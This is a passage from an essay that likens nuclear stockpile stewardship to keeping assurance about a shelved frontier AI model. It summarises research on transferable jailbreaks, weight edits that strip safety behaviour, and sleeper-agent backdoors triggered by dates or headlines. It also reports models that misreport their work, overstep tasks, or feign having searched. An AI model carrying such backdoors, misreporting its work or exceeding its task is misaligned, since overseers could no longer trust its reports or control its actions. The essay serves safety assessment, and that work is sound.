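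*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation affected the results much more than the model version did.

A sceptic could argue that most of this isn't ageing, because a developer could have given the model 64 million tokens on the day of shelving. A later gain would show that the original test was poor, not that the world had changed. That is a fair objection to the AISI figures and a reason to test with very large budgets before shelving. It applies less to scaffolds that only a later model could build. Cheaper computing also changes what an attacker can do, even when every technique was known from the start.

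### New attacks on old safeguards

Safeguards age because attackers keep learning while a shelved model's refusals stay the same. Attackers don't need access to the shelved model to find attacks that may work on it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used an automatic search on openly available models to find inputs that overcame the models' refusals. Many of these inputs also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen.

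Someone who has stolen a model's weights can also alter them. Kadadekar cites research from 2024 in which small alterations damaged a model's safety behaviour but left it largely as useful as before. Anyone who had kept a model from 2023 could have applied the finding to it immediately.

Both kinds of attack weaken the behaviour claim, but not a capability claim that the developer tested without refusals. The outer protections, such as classifiers and monitors, can improve during storage because the developer can replace them without changing the weights. But the baseline tests used the old monitor, so their results don't show how the model and a new monitor work together.

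### Dates, events and the outside world

The passage of time can affect a model's behaviour through its input, because a prompt can reveal that the present is later than the end of the training data. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and testers who never mentioned 2024 would have had no reason to suspect it.

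In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used a more natural cue, training models to misbehave when shown news headlines from after their training data ended. Safety training removed this behaviour more effectively than it removed behaviour tied to simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the largest model they tested. In both studies the researchers planted the behaviour, so neither shows that a model would develop it by accident. Before shelving a model, a developer can test it with future dates and invented headlines, but not with the real headlines that will appear afterwards.

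Moving a model to new machines could also trigger hidden behaviour. Pape and colleagues cite security studies in which attackers exploited tiny numerical differences between platforms to activate such behaviour. A model moved to new hardware therefore needs its behaviour rechecked as well as its ability.

The threshold at which a model counts as dangerous also moves with the outside world, in a direction that is hard to predict. AISI measures progress in hacking by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over two years, the first rate would lengthen the tasks eightfold and the second about 34-fold. Two models released soon afterwards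 exceeded even the faster trend.

If other models improve that quickly, a thief may have little reason to steal an old one, and defenders will have stronger tools for finding and repairing flaws. A shelved model could then become less dangerous without changing. But a stolen model could also use newer systems for the steps it cannot manage alone, and AI agents that it could manipulate may control more machines. A danger threshold that experts set at shelving may therefore be too low or too high two years later. AISI's quick revision of its own estimate is a reason to allow for both possibilities.

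### Tests that go out of date

Even a correct score can lose its meaning when evaluators discover what their tests missed. AISI reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cybersecurity suite, which take a human expert up to 12 hours. A score near 100% sets only a minimum for a model's ability. If a developer had shelved either model based on those tests alone, later assessors would have had no upper bound on what it could do.

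The format of a test also matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) warns that relying on multiple-choice questions could misrepresent what models know about dangerous subjects, and recommends pairing them with other formats. *Frontier Lag* argues more broadly that a capability claim without details of the elicitation applies only to one test configuration.

In one respect, an old model is easier to test than a new one. A new model's training data may include published test questions, which would inflate its score. A model whose training ended in 2026 cannot have learned from a test written in 2028.

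### The running example after two years

On the day of shelving, the developer in the earlier example had a margin of 30 points and an uncertainty of 15, a ratio of 2.0. Suppose that nobody runs the model for two years. Researchers publish better scaffolds, so the allowance for missed abilities rises from 10 points to 25. Experts grow less sure where serious danger begins, and that allowance rises from 5 to 10. The original serving program has stopped working, which adds 5 points for possible faults in a replacement. All these figures are invented, but they show how the argument works:

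U = 25 + 10 + 5 = 40
M/U = 30 / 40 = 0.75

The file is unchanged, but the worst case is now that the model's true score is 50% and danger begins at 40%. The developer can therefore no longer rule out that the model is above the danger threshold, though this does not show that the model has become dangerous.

The formula for pit lifetimes gives the date when the claim expired. The measured margin has not changed, so S is zero, but the uncertainty has grown by 12.5 points a year. The lifetime is therefore (30 − 15) / 12.5, or 1.2 years. A warhead's pit can last a century by the same formula because plutonium changes slowly, whereas methods of testing and attacking AI models change within months.

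The best reply to the claim that dormancy degrades assurance is that uncertainty can also shrink. The accepted minimum lifetime of a pit roughly doubled between the first estimates and 2006, mainly because scientists learned more about the metal even as it aged. Hemley and colleagues noted that the ageing research had even reduced uncertainty about new pits. AI tools are improving too. When Anthropic investigated the reasoning bug in its coding tool, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug in the faulty code when given enough context, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

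Suppose the developer retests its model after two years with the best methods available. The model scores 28% instead of 20%, but the more thorough tests reduce the total uncertainty to 8 points. The margin has fallen to 22 points, and the ratio has risen to 22 / 8, or 2.75. The developer now has better grounds for confidence that the model is below the line, even though the model is more capable than the developer thought.

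So assurance need not decline with time. But it will if the developer puts the model away and does nothing, because outsiders improve their techniques and old software stops working. Strengthening assurance requires someone to apply the new tools to this model or to a close relative.

### An ageing study for models

Running the shelved model every year would measure this drift most directly, but each run carries the risk that the developer wanted to avoid. The developer could learn much of what it needs from retired models that were safe enough to release. Each year, a team would retest several of them with current methods and compare the results with the original assessments. The team would use the average change to estimate how quickly old assessments go out of date, and the largest change to estimate how wrong a single assessment can be.

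The team would vary one thing at a time to learn why a score had changed. In this invented example, a retired model scored 20% when it was new.

| Run | Serving stack | Elicitation | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | Old | Old | 20% |
| First retest | New | Old | Old | 19% |
| Second retest | New | New | Old | 27% |
| Third retest | New | New | New | 31% |

The new stack lowered the score by 1 point, better elicitation raised it by 8, and better grading raised it by 4, for a net drift of 11 points. If the first retest had come out much lower, the team would have looked for a fault in the stack before continuing.

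Suppose five retired models drift by 4, 6, 7, 9 and 14 points in two years. The average, 8, is within the 10-point allowance from the running example, but one of the five models exceeded that allowance, so the average would be a poor guide to the worst case. Even the largest figure is not a safe limit. If the shelved model is as likely as any of the others to have drifted most, there is a one-in-six chance that it has drifted by more than 14 points. With 19 retired models, the chance of exceeding the largest drift would fall to one in twenty.

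A team could start with models of different ages and measure one, two and three years of drift at once, as the laboratories did with pits of different ages. Testers could also use a rough equivalent of spiking plutonium, giving a model far more computing, time and extra training than an attacker could obtain today, to imitate what might be available later. Like spiking, this speeds up one process but may not speed up another. Extra computing can imitate the effect of falling prices, but not attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

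The study would also have to assume that its samples resemble what they stand for, an assumption that troubled the plutonium researchers. Evidence suggests the error could go either way. AISI suspects that the ability to benefit from a larger budget depends on the model, so old and simple models might drift less than a powerful shelved one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, however, scaffolds helped the weaker of two target models more, which suggests that retired models might drift further. The best comparison, if the developer has one, would be a model with training similar to the shelved model's but without the dangerous ability.

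JASON's advice about old data applies here. Early evaluations served other purposes, and many records will lack the prompts, budgets or software versions needed for a fair comparison. A developer that wants useful results in 2030 should choose the models, tasks and grading rules now, and store a full baseline for each. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models, so at least one company could run such a study.

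Drift in ability is the easiest kind to study this way. A developer could also retest how often retired models misreport their work, but models that were honest enough to release may be poor substitutes for one it withheld for deception. Their results could show that the tests for deception had improved, though they would give little idea of what the better tests would find in the shelved model.

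## Predicting behaviour without running the model

Retesting retired models can show how quickly old assessments go out of date, but not what the shelved model would do in a situation nobody tested. Weapons scientists use computer simulation to answer this kind of question.

### How a weapons code earns trust

A weapons code divides the warhead into small cells and the explosion into very short time steps. At each step, it calculates how material, heat and radiation move between neighbouring cells. The equations express well-established physics, such as the conservation of energy, but they also need numbers that can only come from experiments, for instance how much plutonium shrinks under a given pressure. One Nevada facility had completed 193 experimental shots to measure plutonium by 2024, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship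 and Management Plan* (2024).

Some processes, such as the turbulent mixing of two materials, are too fine for the cells to capture. Designers approximate them with a formula that contains an adjustable parameter, which they calibrate by choosing the value that best reproduces old nuclear tests. A good match with those tests proves little, because the designers chose the value to produce it. Validation is a stronger check, in which designers predict the result of an experiment they didn't use for calibration and compare the prediction with the actual result.

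Finer cells make the calculation more accurate, but it needs much more computation. Halving their width in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. In the 1990s the Department of Energy started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (later the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme) to supply the machines and codes. The National Academies report that the codes are now also used for basic science, counter-proliferation and the design of fusion experiments. The programme's El Capitan supercomputer at Livermore can do more than a billion billion calculations a second.

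### Outside the range of the old tests

Critics of the codes point out that a formula fitted to old tests may fail under new conditions. Suppose tests at settings 1, 2 and 3 gave results of 2, 4 and 6. One code uses y = 2x, and another uses y = 2x + 0.1(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Both match all three tests exactly, and at setting 2.5 they differ by less than 1%. At setting 6, the first gives 12 and the second gives 18, and the old tests cannot show which is right.

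The laboratories have acknowledged this limit. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012) explained in a set of slides that designers in the testing years tuned their codes to test results and could then predict how similar weapons would behave, but needed more tests for different conditions. They usually replaced weapons within 10 to 15 years, so nobody studied ageing. Today's warheads are much older and have moved away from the conditions for which the codes were tuned. The National Academies also noted concern about the uneven quality and quantity of the test data available for validation.

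The National Ignition Facility at Livermore lets scientists check simulation codes under some of the extreme conditions inside a nuclear weapon. Its lasers compress a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium until the gas fuses. Simulations had pointed to ignition during the facility's first campaign, but the campaign ended in 2012 without it. Ignition came in December 2022, when a capsule released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered. Researchers could correct their predictions over that decade because they could keep running experiments, whereas they can't detonate warheads to check predictions about them.

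Supporters reply that scientists understand warheads better now than they did when testing stopped. The Department of Energy (2015) claimed that stewardship had produced more detailed knowledge than explosive tests could have. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory cites its three-dimensional model of the energy balance inside an exploding weapon, the first of its kind. Even George Miller, one of the managers who had defended testing in 1987, later accepted that the country had kept its confidence without it. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, he added that the question needs revisiting as the moratorium continues. The claim of better understanding is plausible for individual processes, which scientists can now measure far more closely, but it is harder to establish for the whole sequence, which nobody has observed since 1992.

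### For a model, exact simulation is execution

Each ingredient of a weapons code has a counterpart for a shelved model.

| In a weapons code | For a shelved model |
|---|---|
| Physical equations | The network's own arithmetic, which the developer knows exactly |
| Measured material properties | The weights, which the developer also knows exactly |
| Parameters adjusted to old tests | Unnecessary for an exact calculation, but needed for any shortcut |
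| Old nuclear tests | Scores and transcripts from before shelving |
| Experiments kept out of the adjustment | Forecasts about models that the developer can run |

As the first two rows show, the developer has the advantage of no unknown physics to approximate, but it can't carry out the exact calculation without running the model. This is the main break in the analogy with warheads. Simulating a warhead releases no nuclear energy, but working out exactly what a model would write produces the text itself. If that text is a working cyberattack, the attack now exists. If other software carries out the model's commands, the simulated agent is a real agent.

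Running the model on an isolated machine that discards its output is much less risky than running it on one with an internet connection. Staff can also supply a finished text and have the computer calculate only how likely the model would be to write it. This uses the weights and the same arithmetic as generating text, but produces no text that the staff didn't already have.

Knowing a model's arithmetic would not give a developer its overall rate of misbehaviour. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible answers of just ten tokens, far too many to check individually. Testers therefore have to sample answers even when they can run a model freely.

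A forecast of a model's behaviour avoids the danger of running the model only if it contains less information than the model's actual output. For example, the forecast "It will refuse about 99% of such requests" gives an attacker nothing to use. But it may be wrong, and no theory lets developers derive that percentage from the model's weights, so they have to rely on other methods that they can check only by experience.

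### Extrapolating from smaller models

AI developers already use scaling laws to predict how a large model will turn out before they train it. They train several small models by the same recipe, measure how badly each predicts text (its loss), and fit a curve. A common form is

L(N) = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of weights, E is a floor that extra size cannot lower, and A and α come from the fit. Suppose the loss above the floor is 0.8 for a model with 1 billion weights, 0.4 for 10 billion and 0.2 for 100 billion. It halves with every tenfold increase in size, so the forecast for a trillion weights is 0.1. A developer could apply the same method to a shelved model's smaller siblings without loading the shelved weights.

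Loss is a poor measure of danger, so forecasters also need to predict performance on particular tasks from loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on some. It describes a network trained to forecast task accuracy from a model's loss and its earlier results. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. A developer that had kept early checkpoints could test those weaker versions and forecast the finished model's performance. An error of 2 points would be small beside the 30-point margin in the running example, but an average over 66 tasks does not show how large the error could be on a dangerous task.

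The forecasts also depend on the training recipe staying the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with equal loss have similar abilities only if the mix of training data is fixed, and that even then the link between loss and ability is not always predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training, the later stages of training, gave models built with similar amounts of computing very different abilities. A shelved model's fault may well have arisen in post-training, where a curve fitted to loss is least informative.

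The error of safety probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, has proved more predictable. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted curves to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the probe error in the next size up, which was left out of the fit. The prediction was within 0.02 of the true error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in only 54%. This is validation in the weapons laboratories' sense, but it concerns how well a monitor works, not how often the model misbehaves.

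Scaling laws describe average performance, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that they may miss rare failures and resistance to attack. It adds that a model can improve smoothly on average and still fail badly in a few critical cases. For a shelved model, scaling laws are most useful for spotting a suspicious test result. If results from sibling models predict a score of 35% and the model scored 20%, assessors should suspect that their testers failed to bring out its full ability.

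### Small relatives of the large model

Developers could also build a smaller, similar model and study that instead. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that every company releasing a frontier model should also release an "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. The company would give the analog a closely matching design and the same training data, and then train it to imitate the large model, a process called distillation. The researchers estimated that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000, or 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

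Attempts to predict a model's behaviour without running it rely mainly on experiments with steering vectors, sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Oozeer and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion weights and found a vector that almost disabled the trigger. They then used a small network to translate the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. The translated vectors cut the trigger's success rate in these models from nearly 100% to below 5%, within two percentage points of the rates achieved with vectors made specifically for them.

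Lee and colleagues moved seven vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, where they had much the same effect as vectors made for that model. They derived the conversion between models from a table in each model that stores a row of numbers for every token. A developer can read these tables without running the model, so it could prepare a vector for a shelved model this way, but it would have to run the model to find out whether the vector worked.

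These results are weaker support for prediction than they look. They show that a correction can carry over from one model to another, but not that the two models would misbehave in the same situations. The models were also closer in size than the proposal allows. A model with 1 billion weights is 12.5% of the size of one with 8 billion, while an analog could be at most 5% of the size of its original. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

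A developer would have to distill the analog before shelving the large model, since distillation needs the large model's outputs. The developer could then give the analog the tests that the large model had failed. If the large model misreported its work in 4% of tasks and the analog in 0.5%, the analog would be of little use for studying that fault. Matching rates would be encouraging, but only for the faults that testers already knew about.

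Even a model's immediate predecessor can be a poor guide to its behaviour. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less honest about its work and more likely to overstep its task. Resistance to jailbreaks is a different trait from honesty, and progress in one did not predict progress in the other. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of these faults, which an assessor using GPT-6 Astra as a stand-in would have underestimated.

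### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Statistical forecasts use the model's own outputs to estimate what would happen in a much larger sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single attempt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts will probably look harmless in a single test, but its elicitation probability still helps estimate risk.

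Let p be that probability. The researchers convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records and rare events, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers. In practical terms, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds.

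| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical method. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk.

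Those figures are for the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The researchers never extrapolated more than a thousandfold, and they assumed that future prompts would be of the same kind as the test prompts. That assumption fails when an attacker adapts to the model or when several years of new attack methods have accumulated.

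Measuring very small probabilities takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and then correcting for the change. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered version gives it half the time. Each occurrence of that answer then counts as 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If it occurs in 250 of 500 samples, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But it involves making the model more dangerous, so it is best done before shelving and under strict isolation.

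Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single estimate can depend on a request's wording. An ordinary rewording of one request raised a model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the set at random, so versions of the same request could fall in both parts, which made the test much easier than forecasting the response to a new kind of request.

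*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance of extreme resource use in 12 models and found that it varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts, so a developer can't simply reuse another model's figure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None was both efficient and faithful, even for behaviours simple enough to define by a text pattern.

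All these forecasts need outputs from the model itself. They can extract more information from the tests done before shelving if the developer recorded suitable data. One answer per prompt is not enough, so the baseline should contain many answers to each of the riskiest prompts, or the probabilities the model gave to chosen texts.

### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

Developers can build trust in any of these substitutes by testing them on models that can be run, recording each forecast before scoring it against the model's actual behaviour. OpenAI researchers tried something similar in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They had a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model, then used these replies to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. They fixed the forecasts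 before looking at the real figures, although they had changed part of the method after the model's release. Their approach requires running the new model, so it can't be used on a shelved one, but the scoring would work for any forecast.

They compared their forecasts with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no more accurate on average. They were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A predecessor is thus a good guide when little has changed, but with GPT-6.1 Astra the changes were what mattered.

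The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service. They estimated that with a perfectly matched set-up, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts based on a shelved model's old transcripts would have the same problem if the original serving stack differed from the one of interest.

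A developer could run such trials on released models. One team would treat each model as though it were shelved, using only its siblings, its analog and its early test results, and would give a range for every forecast. Another team would then run the model. If the forecasters claim 90% confidence, about 18 of 20 ranges should contain the true result. If only 12 did, the forecasters would have to widen their ranges, because the chance of that would be less than one in a thousand if their claim were sound and the forecasts independent. The size of the misses matters too. In the running example, a method that had been wrong by 35 points on a comparable model could not by itself support a claim with a margin of 30.

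Like the retests of retired models, these trials would mostly use models that turned out well. A method could score well on twenty ordinary releases and still fail on the first model with a serious regression, just as a weapons code can fail outside the range of its tests. Developers could make the trials harder by including abandoned versions with known regressions and small models trained to misreport their work.

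The developer could also seal some of the shelved model's baseline test results. Before shelving, testers would run an extra set of tasks and lock away the results. Years later, a team with a new forecasting method would predict those results, and a custodian would open some of them to score the prediction. The developer would learn how well the method worked on this particular model without running it again. Each sealed result can be used for only one fair test, because forecasters who have seen it can adjust their method to fit. The supply would therefore run down, and it would cover only the kinds of task that testers had thought of before shelving.

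## Limited runs that stop short of full use

Sealed results run out, and a forecast about a new kind of task eventually needs new measurements. The weapons laboratories get new measurements by running part of an explosion and stopping before the part the moratorium forbids. A hydrodynamic test imitates the whole implosion without plutonium in the pit, while a subcritical experiment uses real plutonium but doesn't start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

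### Mock pits and real plutonium

For a hydrodynamic test, engineers replace the nuclear material with a heavy metal such as depleted uranium or lead. All the other parts can be exact replicas, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The engineers set off the chemical explosive and photograph the collapsing metal with X-rays. DARHT, the laboratory's main machine for these tests, can take four images in quick succession from one direction and a fifth at right angles, while the metal moves at more than 10,000 miles an hour. The images show how much energy the explosive delivers and whether the mock pit collapses evenly, up to the moment when a real one would start its chain reaction. They can't show whether plutonium, especially old plutonium, would have moved as the substitute did.

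Subcritical experiments partly make up for the lack of full nuclear tests. Scientists carry them out nearly 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert in a laboratory called PULSE. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025) quotes Los Alamos physicist Chris Frankle as saying that, without full tests, these experiments are "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium".

Early subcritical experiments used small pieces of plutonium in shapes unlike those in a weapon. *Subcritical Experiments* (Drell, Dyson and colleagues, 1997) reviewed the first two for JASON before they took place. In Holog, 50 grams of explosive would shock a flat plate carrying at most 77.5 grams of plutonium, and a hologram would record the size and speed of the particles that flew off. In Rebound, explosives would drive metal plates into coin-sized samples at up to 2.3 million times atmospheric pressure, to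 measure how far plutonium compresses. More recent experiments use quantities and shapes closer to those in a warhead. Lasers track the moving surface, and a pair of X-ray sources called Cygnus, installed in 2003, records the motion, density and symmetry of the implosion.

Even so, most of this work covers only the early part of an implosion, as the NNSA conceded in a budget document quoted in *What's Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?* (Pincus, 2023). Neither kind of experiment includes boosting or the burning of the secondary, so neither measures a warhead's yield. The laboratories use the results to correct their codes, then use the codes to calculate what the experiments leave out.

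Drell and colleagues wanted the laboratories to save subcritical experiments for questions that easier methods could not answer. Squeezing plutonium slowly in a laboratory press takes hours or days, while an underground experiment takes weeks or months, and researchers can test many explosive effects above ground on other metals. A developer could apply the same rule to a shelved model, running it only when its records, related models and forecasts of its behavior have all failed to answer a question.

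### The limit at criticality

Physics supplies the stopping point. If N splittings start a reaction, and each causes k more on average with k below 1, the total over all generations is

N + Nk + Nk² + … = N / (1 − k)

At k = 0.9 the total is ten times N, and at k = 0.99 it is a hundred times N. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. The nuclear output is therefore a fixed multiple of what started it when k is below 1, but grows until the material flies apart when k is above 1. *Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE)*, a fact sheet from the Nevada site (NNSS), explains that designers keep k below 1 by limiting the amounts of plutonium and explosive and choosing how to arrange them.

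Setting a limit for an experiment is easier than proving that the experiment will stay below it. The detectors planned for Holog could register nuclear yields down to the equivalent of about a milligram of explosive, but a barely critical mass would release far less. Measuring k itself would have required a strong outside source of neutrons, which would have interfered with the other instruments. The laboratories relied instead on calculations, which showed that even arrangements of plutonium "obviously" closer to critical than anything an accident could produce would be subcritical by a wide margin. An expert from the rival laboratory checked each experiment.

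Drell and colleagues agreed that neither experiment could go critical, but did not want later experiments to rely on the same review. Nobody had stated how large the errors in the calculations might be, or worked out how an experiment could go wrong. It wasn't even certain that lumping all the plutonium together was the worst case. Drell's group asked for detailed analysis of "maximum credible accidents".

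Current practice is stricter. Every experiment needs an evaluation showing that it will stay subcritical in both normal and abnormal conditions while staff handle it, according to the *NNSS Report for February 2026* (2026) from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that oversees safety at weapons sites. A new machine called ZEUS should also make it practical to measure directly how close the plutonium comes to going critical. It will fire a burst of neutrons through the plutonium as it implodes and record the gamma rays from the resulting fissions.

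Physics limits the reaction in these experiments, but the strength of the steel vessel around them is a matter of engineering judgement and has to be justified separately. In February 2026 Los Alamos qualified a six-foot vessel for a coming experiment using only some of the requirements in the engineering code for high-pressure vessels. According to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026), the board had doubted in 2024 whether vessels built this way would hold in a worst-case failure. The Department of Energy replied that it had tailored the requirements to the vessel's unusual use.

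Other countries can't easily check that a subcritical nuclear test stayed subcritical. Marvin Adams, then the NNSA's head of defence programmes, suggested that observers could measure how quickly the neutrons and gamma rays die away, since a very rapid drop would indicate that no chain reaction had sustained itself (Kimball, 2024, *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*). By June 2024 the United States, China and Russia had held no technical talks on the idea.

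### How many experiments there have been

The United States had conducted 34 subcritical experiments by 14 May 2024. NNSA (2024) announced that day's experiment and referred to "all 33 previous" ones. Physics Today's *US conducts subcritical nuclear test* (2006) counted 23 between 1997 and August 2006, which is consistent with that total.

Later publications give less exact totals. Gibson wrote "more than 30" in October 2025. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) still gave 34 that December, but the number came from the NNSA's May 2024 announcement, so it doesn't show that the laboratories ran no experiments in the following nineteen months. The NNSA aims to run three experiments a year by the end of the decade. Totals can also depend on what counts as one experiment, because Rebound alone consisted of three separate explosive assemblies.

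### Scorpius

A larger X-ray machine called Scorpius will image the final stage of the implosion, which Cygnus cannot image well. Scorpius is an electron accelerator about 400 feet long, and engineers have to take it underground in pieces that fit in a lift. Its four pulses will produce a series of images of the plutonium, including in full assemblies.

Scorpius is years behind schedule. In 2022 the NNSA was aiming to start experiments with it in fiscal year 2026, according to Exchange Monitor. The agency later adopted a completion date of May 2030 and a budget of $1.8 billion. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise*, by June 2025 the NNSA expected to finish in January 2033 for about $2.2 billion. The original budget had left out work such as integration, testing and storage, and some equipment had become more expensive. The NNSA had also asked for $125 million less for the project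 in 2025 to pay for things it considered more urgent. The tunnels and power supply are a separate project, now 35 months behind its original schedule, partly because of a dispute over the fire extinguishing system.

JASON wants the government to speed up Scorpius because it could reveal more about how pits perform. In its 2026 summary, JASON found that plutonium is ageing slowly and called for experiments with the new equipment before fiscal year 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest. Scorpius can't meet the earlier date on the schedule GAO reported, so the laboratories will have to update their margins for each weapon, due by 2030, without its images. ZEUS may be ready sooner.

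### A ladder of runs for a shelved model

A model's developer doesn't have to wait for a machine like Scorpius. It could run the whole model tomorrow, so it needs a rule about how far to go. The runs available to it fall into five successive levels.

| Rung | What staff do | Main risk | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the weights without calculating any output | Theft of the unlocked file | Where training changed the model |
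| 2 | Pass fixed text through and read the internal activity | Misuse of the token scores | How the model processes known situations, and how likely it finds a given answer |
| 3 | Let it write short answers, with no tools | Dangerous or manipulative text | What it knows, refuses and claims |
| 4 | Let it use imitation tools in a simulated setting | Escape through a software flaw | Whether it oversteps a task or misreports it |
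| 5 | Let it work alone for hours or days | A long chain of harmful actions | How it behaves in something close to real use |

Theft is a risk at every level, because staff have to unlock a copy of the model each time. At the first level, engineers can compare the final weights with earlier checkpoints to see which layers a training stage changed most. This might reveal tampering or show which part of the network to test later, but it provides very little evidence of how the model would behave.

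The second rung can help staff study false reporting. Suppose the baseline includes the log of a task that the model failed but reported as a success. Staff could feed in the log with each of two prewritten reports, one honest and one false, and calculate how likely the model would be to write it. Doing this for hundreds of logs would show where false reports are most likely relative to honest ones, but not the overall rate of false reports. Staff could also run classifiers over the model's internal activity to look for patterns that accompanied deception in other models.

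Short answers reveal what a model knows and what it refuses to do, but the two faults that OpenAI reported in GPT-6.1 Astra mostly appear during tasks. A model without tools can't overstep its permission to use them. Short simulated tasks may still miss a fault that is more likely to appear in longer ones. If a model had an independent 0.2% chance of overstepping at each step, a 20-step test would catch it about 4% of the time, while a 1,000-step job would contain at least one lapse 86% of the time. The developer of such a model therefore most needs evidence from long runs with tools, which it also has the most reason to avoid.

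Each rung also needs its own "maximum credible accident". For the third, that might be one staff member reading working instructions for an attack, and for the fourth, a model loose on the developer's internal network. If the safeguards would not contain that accident, the run shouldn't go ahead, however unlikely the accident seems.

### Looking for a line as clear as criticality

The best candidate lies between the second and third rungs. A model writes by feeding each token it picks back in as input, and on the second rung staff can disable that loop. The model then can't compose a plan or carry one out because its output doesn't lead to more output, which is much the same reason a subcritical mass can't explode. Engineers can confirm from the code that the loop is missing, and this is easier than measuring k in imploding plutonium.

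Another candidate is to run the model on a computer with no network hardware or cable, so software has no connection to open. Such a run can still do harm, but only through what people carry out of the room.

Even if the model is limited to single passes, a determined insider could generate text by hand. Each pass yields a score for every possible next token, so anyone who can see the scores can add the top-scoring token to the text and submit it again. Preventing this requires the machine to withhold the scores or limit the number of passes. The distinctions between less restricted runs are also blurry. A series of short answers can add up to a long one, and someone who types the model's suggested commands into a terminal has in effect given it tools.

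The deeper objection is that harm doesn't jump at the loop as energy does at k = 1. Thousands of long conversations may be harmless, while one word could do damage if an attacker learns from it which of two plans will work. A developer can at least cap how much the model outputs. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so a 200-token answer carries at most about 3,300 bits. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000. A cap like this rules out long attack programs, but it limits dangerous and harmless information equally.

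No rung has a boundary that matches criticality, which sets a fixed limit on harm but is hard to measure. It is easy to check that a run has no loop, but the lack of a loop doesn't set such a limit. A developer can still use the loop as an administrative line, with light approval for runs without one and a separate decision for each run with one.

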